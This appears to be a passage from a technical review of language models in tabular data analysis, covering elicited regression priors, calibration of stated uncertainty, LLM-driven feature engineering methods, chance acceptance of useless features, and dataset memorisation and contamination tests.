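The clearest gain was on the New York sales, where the error with 20 sales was 5.8 per cent below that of the best zero-centred prior. The advantage fell to 2.2 per cent with 50 sales and was gone by 100. Predictions from 20 sales were still poor. The prices were standardised, so always guessing the average would give an error of roughly 1.

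The diabetes row shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The language model's prior lowered the error by 13 per cent compared with N(0, 1), but a zero-centred prior with a sensible width achieved nearly all of that without any medical knowledge. The remaining difference of 0.8 per cent could be chance. N(0, 1) is a weak baseline here because it allows coefficients far larger than any in the data. Capstick and colleagues also used it as their main comparison, so some of the gains from AutoElicit may come from narrower priors rather than from knowledge of the domain.

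On the real California data, the language model's prior did 25 per cent worse than the best zero-centred one because of a few extreme test cases. Among cases within the range of the training data, it did better, with an error of 0.686 compared with 0.722. The choice of prior therefore depends on whether the user cares more about typical houses or about the worst mistakes.

The other two datasets had yes-or-no outcomes. On the breast cancer dataset, where Claude's priors helped at 20 cases, Gemini's raised the log-loss from 0.279 to 0.323. For the last dataset, a stress test, Zou and Liu drew the true coefficients at random so that any knowledge the language model had would be misleading, and Claude's priors raised the log-loss by 0.095.

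Six datasets is a small sample, and researchers can be tempted to choose ones that suit their method. Zou and Liu therefore fixed a selection rule in advance and applied it to public collections, which gave them 18 more problems, all with priors from Gemini Flash-Lite. With 20 cases, these priors beat the best zero-centred or flat prior on six problems, did clearly worse on four, and differed little on the other eight. The gains ranged from 1.7 to 7.4 per cent and the losses from 8.8 to 57 per cent. In the median problem, the error rose by just under 1 per cent.

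The four losses have partial explanations. Two of the datasets were artificial, and their descriptions did not match the process that generated the data. In a third, on air quality, two features almost determined the outcome, so their true coefficients were very large. The comparison also favors the classical priors, because it uses whichever one turned out best for each problem, which nobody knows in advance. Compared with N(0, 1), the language model's priors lowered the error on 14 of the 18 problems.

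A bigger limitation is that most of these results come from one small model. Claude Opus 4.7 supplied priors for only five datasets. Stronger models may well judge effect sizes better. On the simulated California data, a newer Gemini Flash model's guesses were about 40 per cent closer to the true coefficients than Claude's or Flash-Lite's. The audit also included no problem with more than ten features.

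### Why asking again adds little

People often average several answers from a language model, which works if the answers' errors are independent. Zou and Liu measured how strongly the errors in different answers correlate across all the coefficients in a dataset. The correlations were 0.93 to 0.99 between repeated answers and 0.92 to 0.99 between answers to different wordings of the question. They were 0.89 to 0.99 between Claude and Gemini, so even when the models come from different companies, their errors are largely the same.

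If K answers have errors of equal variance s² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is s²(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K. The average is therefore worth

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent answers. For 20 answers with a correlation of 0.95, this is 20/19.05, or about 1.05. A hundred answers are also worth about 1.05, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/0.95. In the audit, the average of 20 answers from Gemini Flash-Lite was no closer to the true coefficients than a single answer. Averaging 60 answers over 20 wordings, much as AutoElicit does, helped slightly on diabetes and made the guesses worse on California and New York housing.

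Averaging like this mostly wastes money, but some other ways of combining answers make the result look far too certain. Several proposed systems multiply the bell curves from different answers or agents, which adds up their precisions. Twenty curves with a standard deviation of 0.2 then become one with a standard deviation of 0.2/√20, or 0.045, as if there had been 20 independent experts. On the diabetes data, intervals meant to contain 90 per cent of the true coefficients contained 76 per cent with one answer and 10 per cent with 20. AutoElicit's mixture avoids this problem because it averages the curves, so adding more of them doesn't in itself make it narrower.

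Much of the shared error arises because language models tend to give the effect each feature appears to have on its own, whereas a regression coefficient measures a feature's effect with the others held fixed. Suppose that only the last creatinine value affects the length of stay, with a coefficient of 0.5, and that the highest creatinine value has a correlation of 0.8 with it. On its own, the highest value appears to have an effect of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The correct coefficients are 0.5 and 0, but a language model that estimates each feature separately would give 0.5 and 0.4, counting creatinine almost twice.

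On the diabetes data, the elicited means correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the effects of single features but only at 0.44 to 0.61 with the regression coefficients. The exaggerated effect of age that Riegler and colleagues observed may have the same cause. Their regression also included maximum heart rate, which falls with age, and blood pressure, which tends to rise, so these columns could account for part of what doctors usually attribute to age.

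Zou and Liu consider this explanation firm only for the simulated California data, whose features are strongly correlated. There it accounted for 97 per cent of the squared error, and removing this part lowered the correlations between different models' errors from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. On the stress test the errors stayed highly correlated, so the models must share other errors.

Telling Gemini to hold the other features fixed, and giving it all the correlations between features, made almost no difference on the real California data. Converting the separate effects into regression coefficients by algebra made the predictions worse on all four datasets, probably because the conversion magnifies small errors. In the creatinine example, it correctly turns separate effects of 0.5 and 0.4 into coefficients of 0.5 and 0. But if the language model rounds the second effect up to 0.5, both coefficients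 become 0.28. Language models do round. In the audit, 98 per cent of the means were multiples of 0.05.

A language model's guesses at the effects of single features can still be useful. Priors centred on effects estimated from the 20 training cases gave errors 7 to 13 per cent higher than priors centred on the language model's guesses.

### How far to trust the stated uncertainty

The standard deviation matters as much as the mean, because it determines how much weight the guess gets. If it is well calibrated, a 95 per cent interval should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 per cent of the time.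 Among the Claude models, the figure was about 43 per cent for the larger Opus 4.5 and about 10 per cent for the small Haiku 4.5. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve the results.

Those questions concern averages and percentages, which are simpler than regression coefficients. Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, studied a quantity closer to a coefficient, the correlation between two named variables. They asked GPT-4o to estimate the correlation for each of 2,096 pairs, giving a mean and a standard deviation. The resulting 95 per cent intervals contained 49 per cent of the true correlations.

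The reason was that GPT-4o gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 74 per cent of the pairs. It did the same for 46 of 50 pairs whose names were random strings, which carried no information about the correlation. If two variables are unrelated, the correlation in a sample of n cases has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is about 0.1 for n = 100. When Gong and Castro Fernandez asked GPT-4o what sample size it was assuming, it answered 100 every time. Its standard deviations therefore seem to describe how much a correlation varies between samples of 100, rather than the uncertainty in its estimate of the correlation.

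In Zou and Liu's audit, the coverage of the intervals varied by dataset and model. Claude's 95 per cent intervals contained all ten coefficients on the diabetes data but only four of ten on the breast cancer data, where Gemini Flash-Lite's contained one of ten. A user with a new dataset cannot tell in advance how reliable the intervals will be.

Researchers can use known answers to similar questions to correct the width of a model's intervals. Gong and Castro Fernandez ignored the stated standard deviation and used the probabilities that GPT-4o assigned to different numerical answers. They spread each answer into a bell curve and chose the curve's width using 300 other pairs with known correlations. The best width was 0.4, and the new intervals contained 89 per cent of the true values. Hobor and colleagues used conformal prediction, which measures how far past guesses missed in units of the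 stated interval's width. If 95 per cent of past guesses missed by at most 1.5 widths, a new guess of 30 with a stated interval 10 wide becomes 30 ± 15. This brought most intervals close to 95 per cent coverage. Both methods need similar questions with known answers, and a hospital with one small table rarely has known coefficients to calibrate against.

### Letting the data decide

A single table can still show whether the guesses fit it, as long as it has several features. Zou and Liu kept the language model's means, discarded its standard deviations and chose the width that made the observed data most probable. For p uncorrelated features the best width has a simple formula:

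τ² = (average of (b − m)² over the p coefficients) − σ²/n, or zero if this is negative.

The last term is the average squared gap that chance alone would produce, which is 0.05 with 20 patients and σ² = 1. If the average squared gap between the estimates from the data and the guesses is 0.06, τ² is 0.01 and the guesses get 83 per cent of the weight. If it is 0.30, τ² is 0.25 and the guesses get 17 per cent.

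On the stress test, this reduced the harm at 20 cases from 0.095 to 0.023. The loss fell from 17.5 to 4.3 per cent on the air quality data, and from 57 to 1.9 per cent on the worst of the 18 problems. When the guesses are good, it increases the error slightly. On the three datasets where the language model had helped, the error was 0.5 to 2.5 per cent higher than with the language model's own standard deviations.

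A second safeguard is to mix the resulting prior with a neutral one such as N(0, 1), weighting each according to how probable the data are under it. If the two start with equal weight and the data are four times as probable under the language model's prior, that prior's weight rises to 80 per cent. Capstick and colleagues use the same ratio, called a Bayes factor, to choose between priors. In the audit, the mixture reduced the harm on the stress test further, to 0.010, and kept about 90 per cent of the gain over N(0, 1) on diabetes and New York sales. On the outside problems, its error was at most 7.5 per cent above that of the best of N(0, 1), the language model's original prior and the mixture itself.

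Mixing was safer than an all-or-nothing choice. Zou and Liu tried a rule that used the language model's original prior only if its means were closer to the estimates from the data than zero was. The harmful air quality prior passed this test every time, because the true coefficients were so large that even a bad guess was closer to them than zero was.

Neither remedy makes the final intervals trustworthy. When the width was chosen from the data, the posterior's 90 per cent intervals contained only 33 to 71 per cent of the coefficients at 20 cases, compared with 90 to 94 per cent under the neutral prior, N(0, 1). A hospital reporting how strongly creatinine affects length of stay would do better to take its margin of error from the neutral prior, even if the language model's guesses improve its predictions.

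## Building new features from existing columns

A language model can also add a column to the hospital's table by writing a short program that computes it from existing ones, such as the rise in creatinine between admission and discharge. Data scientists call this feature engineering and have automated parts of it for years. Conventional tools apply a fixed list of operators, such as adding, dividing or averaging within a group, and keep the results that predict best. A table of 200 columns gives them 19,900 pairs to consider. *KnowFeat* (You, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tools treat age × income exactly like age × postcode.

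A language model can use the column names to choose sensible combinations to try first. The hospital needs the model only while building the features, because the finished code runs on each new patient without it.

### The CAAFE loop

Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023), in *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science*, introduced CAAFE (context-aware automated feature engineering), which many later systems build on or compete with. Each round has five steps:

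1. The prompt gives GPT-4 a description of the dataset, the name and type of each column, the share of missing values and ten sample rows.
2. GPT-4 writes Python code for a new feature, with a comment explaining why the feature should be useful.
3. CAAFE runs the code. If the code fails, the error message goes into the next prompt.
4. CAAFE trains a classifier with and without the new feature and compares the two on ten random validation splits.
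5. If the mean change in accuracy and the mean change in AUC average out above zero, the feature stays. Otherwise CAAFE discards it.

After ten rounds, Hollmann and colleagues tested the new features on the half of the data that CAAFE had not used. The features raised the mean AUC across 14 small datasets from 0.798 to 0.822, and AUC improved on 11 of them. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it improved on only six.

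More than three-quarters of the gain came from one dataset of final positions in noughts and crosses, where the AUC rose from 0.699 to 0.954. The average gain on the other 13 datasets was about 0.006. The label in the noughts and crosses dataset was a win for x, according to the description, meaning three in a row, so GPT-4 could write code that counted completed lines. Few real problems have a label that can be worked out from the columns using a rule someone can write down, and readmission is certainly not one of them.

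### A ratio worked by hand

Suppose the readmission table contains urea and creatinine, two waste products that the kidneys remove from the blood. In CAAFE's format, a language model might propose:

```
# Feature: urea_creatinine_ratio
# Usefulness: a high ratio suggests dehydration, and patients
# who go home dehydrated are more likely to return.
df['urea_creatinine_ratio'] = df['urea'] / df['creatinine']
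```

The physiology is sound. When the body is short of water, the kidneys take back urea along with the water but leave the creatinine, so the ratio rises. Four invented patients show how the ratio can predict better than either column:

| Patient | Urea | Creatinine | Ratio | Returned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 1.6 | 30 | yes |
| B | 28 | 0.8 | 35 | yes |
| C | 40 | 2.5 | 16 | no |
| D | 15 | 1.0 | 15 | no |

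There are four ways to pair a patient who returned with one who didn't. Urea is higher in the returning patient in three of the pairs, creatinine in one, and the urea-to-creatinine ratio in all four, so the ratio has an AUC of 1.

On the hospital's full table, the effect would be much smaller. If the ratio raised AUC by an average of 0.003 and accuracy by an average of 0.001 over ten validation splits, the mean of the two gains would be 0.002, so the ratio would stay in the feature set.

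The comment about dehydration played no part in that calculation, so the scores would have been the same whatever explanation the language model had given. The ratio also rises with bleeding in the stomach, which adds urea to the blood, and it tends to be high in frail patients, whose small muscles produce little creatinine. If frailty explains the prediction, giving patients more fluids before discharge won't keep them out of hospital. One further test is to replace the ratio with 1/creatinine. If the improvement is just as large, urea adds nothing, and the dehydration explanation loses most of its support.

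CAAFE produced a similar case for patients with sore throats. It combined fever and a runny nose into one feature, with a comment that these are common symptoms of respiratory infections, including streptococcal ones. Doctors usually take a runny nose as a sign of a virus rather than streptococcus. The feature could still pass the check, because the classifier learns from the data whether the feature indicates a higher or lower chance of streptococcus.

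Comments can still help a reviewer spot problems. Hollmann and colleagues invented a dataset of first names in which all the men were doctors and all the women were nurses. GPT-4 proposed a column for names ending in "a", with a comment that there might be a gender bias in the professions.

### Rules and evolving programs

CAAFE needs enough labelled cases for its validation splits. *Large Language Models Can Automatically Engineer Features for Few-Shot Tabular Learning* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) presents FeatLLM, which works with as few as four labelled cases. GPT-3.5 first describes how each column probably relates to the label, using only general knowledge. It then uses the labelled cases to write ten rules for each class, such as "more than two admissions in the past year" for patients who return to hospital. Given a second prompt, it turns the rules into code, and each rule becomes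 a feature that is 1 if a patient satisfies it and 0 otherwise.

The labelled cases determine how much each rule counts. For each class, FeatLLM adds up the weights of the rules that the patient satisfies, then converts the totals into probabilities. If a patient satisfies two rules for returning, with weights 0.8 and 0.5, and one for not returning, with weight 0.6, the probability of return is

e^1.3 / (e^1.3 + e^0.6) = 67 per cent.

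The weights cannot be negative, so fitting them to the data can remove a bad rule's effect but cannot reverse it. FeatLLM repeats the whole procedure 20 times and averages the predicted probabilities.

With four labelled cases, FeatLLM averaged an AUC of 0.779 over 11 datasets, compared with 0.655 for logistic regression. With 16 cases the gap was smaller, 0.807 against 0.763. Leaving out the general-knowledge step lowered AUC by 5 points with four cases but by less than 2 with 64, which fits the usual pattern that prior knowledge matters most when data are scarce.

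Han and colleagues also report that 79 per cent of the rules were useful before fitting, as were 91 per cent of those that kept a substantial weight afterwards. However, they counted any rule with an AUC above 0.5 as useful, and about half of all rules with no predictive value would score above 0.5 by chance.

*LLM-FE* (Abhyankar, Shojaee and Reddy, 2025) treats feature engineering as an evolutionary search. It keeps many competing programs, each of which may create several features, whereas CAAFE builds on a single version of the table. Every prompt contains a few earlier programs that scored well, and the language model writes three new ones, often by altering or combining the old. A predictive model such as XGBoost then scores them on validation cases. LLM-FE divides the programs into three populations so that one early success doesn't take over the search. Within a population, it groups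 programs by score, and the chance of drawing examples from a group with score s is proportional to e^(s/τ). If τ is 0.02, a group scoring 0.80 is 2.7 times as likely to supply examples as one scoring 0.78.

In tests on 19 classification datasets with GPT-3.5, LLM-FE had a mean rank of 1.42, compared with 3.47 for CAAFE and 3.95 for the original columns. Many of the gains were small. On the heart disease dataset, accuracy rose from 0.858 to 0.866, while the scores varied by 0.01 to 0.02 between random splits.

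Researchers disagree about how much the search contributes. Abhyankar and colleagues' method scored 0.59 without evolutionary refinement and 0.63 without the column names and task description, on a scale where the full method scores 1. In *FAMOSE*, Burghardt, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that proposes, tests and revises features. They suspect that it does well because its prompt records what has and hasn't worked. But *TabDAG* (2026), which uses evolutionary search, achieved much of its gain with the language model's first proposals, before any search. *TabDAG* also cautions that the rankings of competing methods remain uncertain.

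### A preference for simple operators

Some language models rely heavily on basic arithmetic when choosing how to combine columns. In *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data*, Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024) gave four models a list of 21 operators and asked for one new feature at a time. They used 27 datasets, after excluding eight that at least one model might have memorised. They requested 20 features for each of ten folds of a dataset, and repeated this five times with the operators in a different order (27 × 10 × 20 × 5 = 27,000 features). For comparison, they ran OpenFE, a conventional search tool, and treated its choices as a stand-in for the best ones.

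| Method | Most frequent operator | Datasets improved | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFE | rank within a group (13%) | 21 of 27 | +0.64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | mean within a group (19%) | 16 of 27 | +0.17% |
| Mistral-7B | mean within a group (21%) | 14 of 27 | +0.16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | multiply (32%) | 10 of 27 | −0.51% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | divide (27%) | 6 of 27 | −1.16% |

A rank within a group might be the rank of a patient's creatinine among patients on the same ward. Five operators (the four basic arithmetic operators and one that joins two categories) made up 94 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's features, whereas it took ten to make up 90 per cent of OpenFE's. The two small open models spread their choices more widely than the two commercial ones. When Küken and colleagues replaced the operators' names with numbers, the preference disappeared, so the models were responding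 to the operators' names, not their positions in the list.

It is less clear that simple operators caused the losses. Küken and colleagues inspected the datasets with the largest gains and losses and found that no operator or type of operator dominated.

Simple combinations can also work well. Batista (2025), in *Embedding Domain-Specific Knowledge from LLMs into the Feature Engineering Pipeline*, gave GPT-4o only the column names and the goal. For predicting the strength of concrete, it suggested 12 features, including ratios of ingredients and the logarithm of the concrete's age. These features cut a linear model's error from 10.4 to 6.9, but a random forest's only from 6.2 to 5.7, probably because a forest can approximate many such combinations by itself. The gains were consistent on three of the 11 datasets, and heart disease was not one of the three.

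On four of the datasets, Küken and colleagues found that the larger GPT-4o chose more varied operators than GPT-4o-mini but still favoured simple ones. LLM-FE prompts the model for complex features, and its search retained far more group averages than CAAFE, where multiplication and division accounted for up to 75 per cent of operators. All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and there is little evidence on newer ones, so today's frontier models may behave differently.

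### Adding medical guidelines

Column names are a brief hint, and a hospital could also supply written expert knowledge. You and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with KnowFeat, in which the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads a list of risk indicators, rules and expert opinions before it proposes features. For heart disease, the list had 30 items drawn from sources such as medical guidelines. Each feature must cite the items behind it and then pass three checks:

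- The code has to run.
- The feature has to separate the classes better than 95 per cent of 100 columns of random noise, without nearly duplicating a feature already accepted.
- It has to raise the AUC of an XGBoost model.

You and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset before generating any features and used it only for the final scores.

The heart disease experiment gives no good reason to think that adding medical knowledge helped. The AUC was 0.920 when the language model saw only column names and basic statistics, and 0.928 when it was also given medical knowledge, but the original columns alone also scored 0.928. Three complete reruns with the same settings gave 0.927, 0.926 and 0.923. Another series, which added the knowledge one type at a time, gave 0.922, 0.920, 0.925 and 0.920. The test set had fewer than 200 patients, and the 95 per cent interval around 0.928 runs from 0.888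 to 0.964.

The reruns also produced almost entirely different features. On average, two runs on heart disease shared under 4 per cent of their feature names, although their AUCs were nearly equal. If many unrelated sets of features predict equally well, passing the checks is only weak evidence that the reasons given for a set are correct.

Among seven methods compared on 12 public datasets, KnowFeat had the best average rank on the untouched cases, at 2.3. LLM-FE averaged 3.8, the original columns 4.0, CAAFE 4.5 and FeatLLM 4.6, so two of the best-known methods did worse than no feature engineering. FeatLLM was at a disadvantage because it is designed for a handful of labelled examples, and these datasets had hundreds or thousands. KnowFeat's median gain over the original columns was only 0.0025. Its largest gain by far, from 0.737 to 0.853, was in predicting which telephone customers would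 leave, one of the datasets for which it had no expert knowledge.

The citations have a practical use even where accuracy doesn't change. In a dataset on money laundering, one record links the ratio of incoming to outgoing transactions to rules about accounts that collect money from many sources. Staff at a Chinese bank said such records cut the time to review a feature from two or three hours to 15–30 minutes. A reviewer can look up the rule and judge whether it is true, although the citation alone doesn't show that the predictive model uses the ratio for that reason.

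### Features from text and tables together

A hospital's notes contain information that cannot be calculated from its table of laboratory results. In Barlier and Skrlj's method, a language model sees cases that the current model has ranked wrongly and then proposes features. In September 2026, they tested the method on three public datasets that combine text with ordinary columns. The tasks were to predict whether a Kickstarter project would reach its funding goal, whether readers would find an Amazon book review helpful, and whether a Stack Overflow programming question was of high quality. GPT-5.4 proposed the features, and a search picked the best ten. They compared these features with weighted word counts and with embeddings, which turn a text into a vector of numbers without readable meanings.

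| Inputs | Kickstarter | Amazon books | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | 0.744 | 0.761 | 0.854 |
| Table and word counts | 0.753 | 0.825 | 0.947 |
| Table and embeddings | 0.757 | 0.820 | 0.951 |
| Table and ten language-model features | 0.764 | 0.837 | 0.932 |
| All of these | 0.769 | 0.851 | 0.970 |

Ten readable features beat the embeddings on two of the three datasets, and on all three they added information that the other methods had missed. The most influential feature for Kickstarter was how specific the main noun in the project's title is, which nobody would have found in the table.

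Showing the language model its errors mostly saved time. On Kickstarter, the method with this feedback passed the final score of a version without it within four rounds. After 15 rounds, it had raised the AUC by 0.0225, compared with 0.0212 for the version without feedback.

Fifteen rounds of about 90 proposals produce about 1,350 candidates. Barlier and Skrlj report cross-validated scores but don't clearly describe a separate test set that wasn't used for selection. The gains over the table alone are probably too large to be due to chance in datasets of 60,000 to 80,000 rows, but a difference of 0.0013 between two versions could easily be. Their strongest evidence comes from live advertising, where one model with the added features increased gross revenue by 6.6 per cent on new traffic. The features also slowed predictions by 30 to 50 per cent across the two models in use.

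### Useless features that pass by chance

A system that tests many candidates on the same validation cases will accept some worthless ones. Suppose a language model proposes 200 useless features and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the rate at which random noise passes a single statistical threshold in KnowFeat. On average, 200 × 0.05 = 10 will pass. If the candidates are independent, the chance that none passes is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,000.

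The problem remains even when some of the candidates are useful. If 20 more candidates do help and the check detects 80 per cent of them, the hospital accepts 16 useful features and 10 useless ones. That makes 38 per cent of its new columns worthless, and each comes with a plausible explanation.

CAAFE accepts a feature if it brings any average improvement above zero, which is more lenient than a 5 per cent test. A useless feature can pass nearly half the time, although CAAFE limits how many get through by trying only ten rounds. Hollmann and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is not a statistical test. Küken and colleagues used a similar rule. Their features from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-flash that raised the AUC in validation lowered it on average in testing. A likely cause is that some features passed by chance, though Küken and colleagues left the cause open.

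Selecting features by their validation scores also inflates the scores of those selected. If chance alone moves the validation AUC by a standard deviation of 0.005, the best of 200 useless features will appear to raise it by about 0.014, but the gain will disappear on new patients.

The solution is a test set that nobody uses until the end. The hospital sets aside, say, a fifth of its patients before the language model sees any sample rows, and doesn't use them to choose features, thresholds or the number of rounds. It then scores the finished model on them once. Because the hospital tests only one model on these patients, the number of earlier candidates doesn't inflate its score. If the hospital dislikes the result, changes some features and tests again on the same patients, they become another validation set, and the hospital needs new patients for the final test.

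An untouched test set shows whether the new features help as a group, but not which of them are useless. To find the useless ones, the hospital can repeat the check on the accepted features with a second batch of new patients, separate from the final test set. On average, about 0.5 of the 10 useless features and 13 of the 16 useful ones would pass again. If there are too few patients for a second batch, the hospital can require much stronger evidence for each candidate, such as a false-pass rate of 0.05/200 = 0.00025, but it would lose more of the useful features. It can also use a Bayesian method that weighs the evidence for each one.

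## Knowledge of the domain or memory of the dataset

Setting aside a fifth of the cases gives a fair test only if those cases were not in the language model's training text. This is usually true of a hospital's own records, but the rows of a public dataset may have been online for years, labels included, and may be part of that text. Researchers call this contamination. Most of the experiments described so far used public datasets, such as breast cancer and California housing, so some of the language models' success may have come from memorizing those datasets.

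### Four sources of the same suggestion

Suppose a language model recommends blood glucose for predicting diabetes, and glucose turns out to be the most predictive column in a well-known dataset about Pima women in Arizona. The model could have arrived at this suggestion in four ways. It may have memorised the dataset's rows. It may have been trained on some of the many tutorials that analyse this dataset and name glucose as its best predictor. It may have learned from medical texts that doctors diagnose diabetes by measuring glucose. Or it may have inferred from the column's name and description what the column measures and why that would matter.

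Memorised rows are useless to another hospital, because its patients are different. Published findings carry over only as far as the new patients resemble the old ones. Medical facts hold in most hospitals and most years, although a new treatment or test can make them outdated. Reasoning from column names should carry over furthest, even to a column that nobody has written about, as long as the name is accurate. On the original dataset, all four lead to the same suggestion, so a hospital can't tell from a good score there which one the model used.

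*Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and Caruana, 2024) draws a related distinction between memorising a dataset's rows and learning its statistical patterns. Given only the name of the California housing dataset and its columns, GPT-3.5 generated new rows whose features were correlated much as in the real data. It could not reproduce random rows, but it had evidently learned much of what an analysis of the dataset would find.

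### Testing for memorised rows

Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in a second paper called *Elephants Never Forget*, used four tests for memorised rows. They rely on the fact that most public tables circulate as text files with one line per row:

- The header test shows the model the first few rows of the file and asks for the next ones.
- The row completion test does the same from a random position in the file.
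- The feature completion test gives all the values in a random row except a distinctive one, such as a passenger's name or a measurement with many decimal places.
- The first token test asks only for the beginning of the next row and compares the model's accuracy with always guessing the most common beginning.

A model can't work out the third decimal of a random patient's measurement from medical knowledge, so passing one of these tests is strong evidence that it memorised the data. Failing is only weak evidence that it didn't, because the model may have memorised rows that the prompt doesn't lead it to reproduce.

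GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed the header test on all six datasets that were freely available before 2021: Titanic passengers, census incomes, Pima diabetes, wine, irises and California housing. GPT-4 also reproduced random rows from four of them and could generate the entire iris and wine datasets. For census incomes and California housing, the models reproduced only the first rows, which programming notebooks often print. The tests found no memorisation of five datasets that were not freely available before 2022.

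Other researchers have used the same tests. *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree* (2024) reports that at least one leading model had partly memorised 62 per cent of 13 public datasets. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) found signs that GPT-4o had memorised a heart disease dataset.

A multiple-choice test can detect weaker memory of a dataset than a test of exact recall can. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, hid about a fifth of the columns in a row and asked models to pick the real completion from five options. All six models in the final comparison beat random guessing on the census data, although several open models could not reproduce any of 250 census rows in the exact-recall tests. Silvestri and colleagues count any result better than guessing as contamination, but a model that knows husbands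 are married can rule out some false census rows without having seen the table.

They found no contamination of the Pima diabetes data, which GPT-4 had reproduced row by row. But they tested different, mostly much smaller models, and finding no contamination in one model doesn't rule it out in another.

Newer models also recognise old datasets. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 labelled examples from every class but one, then asked it to label cases from the missing class. A classifier that learns only from the examples would get every case wrong, because it has never seen the right label. Claude got almost all of them right on iris and breast cancer data, and many on wine and bank data. Garnelo and Czarnecki attribute this to memorisation, although a model could also notice that the new cases look different and guess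 that they belong to another class. Memorisation may also partly explain why Claude's priors for breast cancer were helpful in the audit by Zou and Liu.

### Accuracy on old and new datasets

Bordt and colleagues then measured how much memorisation improved GPT-4's predictions. They gave it 20 labelled cases and asked it to label others, presenting each dataset in several formats. In the original format, the prompt named the dataset and kept its column names and values. In the reworded format, "BMI" became "Body mass index", numbers were mostly rounded and the prompt no longer named the dataset. In the neutral format, the columns became X1, X2 and so on, and all numbers were standardised.

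| Dataset | Original | Reworded | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic (memorised) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Census income (memorised in part) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Pima diabetes (memorised) | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Wine (memorised) | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Iris (memorised) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 2022 survey, income (new) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 2022 survey, travel (new) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
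| Intensive care (new) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Credit risk (behind registration) | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Rewording lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 6 percentage points on average across the five memorised datasets, with the Titanic dataset accounting for half of that drop. On the four new datasets, accuracy rose by about a point. Rewording kept the meaning of the columns, so it probably lowered accuracy on the memorised datasets by making familiar rows harder to recognise. Replacing the reworded names with neutral ones lowered accuracy by a further 8 points on the memorised datasets and about 15 on the new ones. GPT-4 therefore used real knowledge about incomes and patients on data it had not memorised. Even so, it didn't beat logistic regression on any of the new datasets, whereas its original Titanic score was far above logistic regression's 0.79.

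Financial data show that memorised values carry over poorly to a new year. An earlier version of GPT-4, with training data ending in 2021, predicted the next day's value of the Nasdaq index from the previous 20 days. Its typical error was 0.07 per cent for 2020 and 1.30 per cent for 2022. In 2022, repeating the previous day's value gave an error of 1.20 per cent.

In these experiments, language models made predictions. A model that only proposes features never outputs a memorised label, but it can propose features that people have already found to work on the test dataset and described in tutorials. The test score then overstates how well its proposals would work on a hospital's own table.

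### Contamination in a model trained on tables

Researchers usually can't search a commercial model's training data, but they can search the roughly four million web tables used to train Tabula-8B, a version of the open language model Llama 3 8B. Its developers acknowledged that up to a third of their test datasets might be among those tables, but expected little effect on the results.

Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, searched those tables for the datasets on which Tabula-8B had done best and found contamination in eight of the top ten. Tabula-8B was 99.6 per cent accurate on a dataset about women's employment, but all 753 test rows were in the training data with their labels. Some Bitcoin records appeared in up to four training files, each with the closing price that Tabula-8B had to predict.

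For one of the eight, the task was to predict the day of the week of an exercise session from details that included its date. The training data contained no exercise records, and so no matching rows, but a search for one of the dates together with "Tuesday" gave 844 matches in unrelated tables. Gorla and Puduppully class this as leakage because Tabula-8B could look up the answer instead of calculating it. But this kind of memory would work just as well for another company's exercise records. The model would need calendar arithmetic only for dates that no old table lists, such as next year's.

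To see what the table training had added, Gorla and Puduppully compared Tabula-8B with a version of Llama trained on general instructions and on examples of the answer format. The models had to identify which quarter of the range a number falls in, and the comparison measured how far each model's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common answer. On 12 financial datasets, Tabula-8B's margin was 66 percentage points, compared with 48 for the other model. It had no advantage on 14 non-financial datasets, where its margin was 6.5 points and the other model's was 6.7.

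Their search covered only Tabula-8B's best results, so it cannot show how common contamination is across all 165 datasets they evaluated. Tabula-8B is also small by current standards, and a larger model might learn more from the same tables.

### What an anonymised control removes

The language models in Zou and Liu's audit mostly declined to guess when they weren't given variable names. When told to guess anyway, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave much the same pattern for every problem, with a positive first coefficient, a negative second and a positive third. Its signs were right 52 per cent of the time, about as often as a coin toss would be.

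An anonymised control rules out the explanation that the language model's prior helps merely because it is narrower than the alternative, since the names would then make no difference. But the control removes meaning and memory together. The word "glucose" can call up memorised rows, published findings and medical facts, and it also gives the model something to reason from. Feature-selection experiments that used neutral names have the same ambiguity.

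Bordt and colleagues' rewording is more informative because it keeps the meaning while making the rows harder to recognise. But a model can still draw on published findings, since "Body mass index" can prompt it to recall the same tutorials as "BMI".

### House sales after the training cutoff

A model cannot have memorized data recorded after its training ended. For the New York house sales in their audit, Zou and Liu collected 1,434 records dated between 20 May and 30 June 2026. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which supplied the priors, has a stated knowledge cutoff of January 2025, and they gave it no search tool. A stated cutoff is probably a safe limit, since *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) cites evidence that models' knowledge usually ends earlier.

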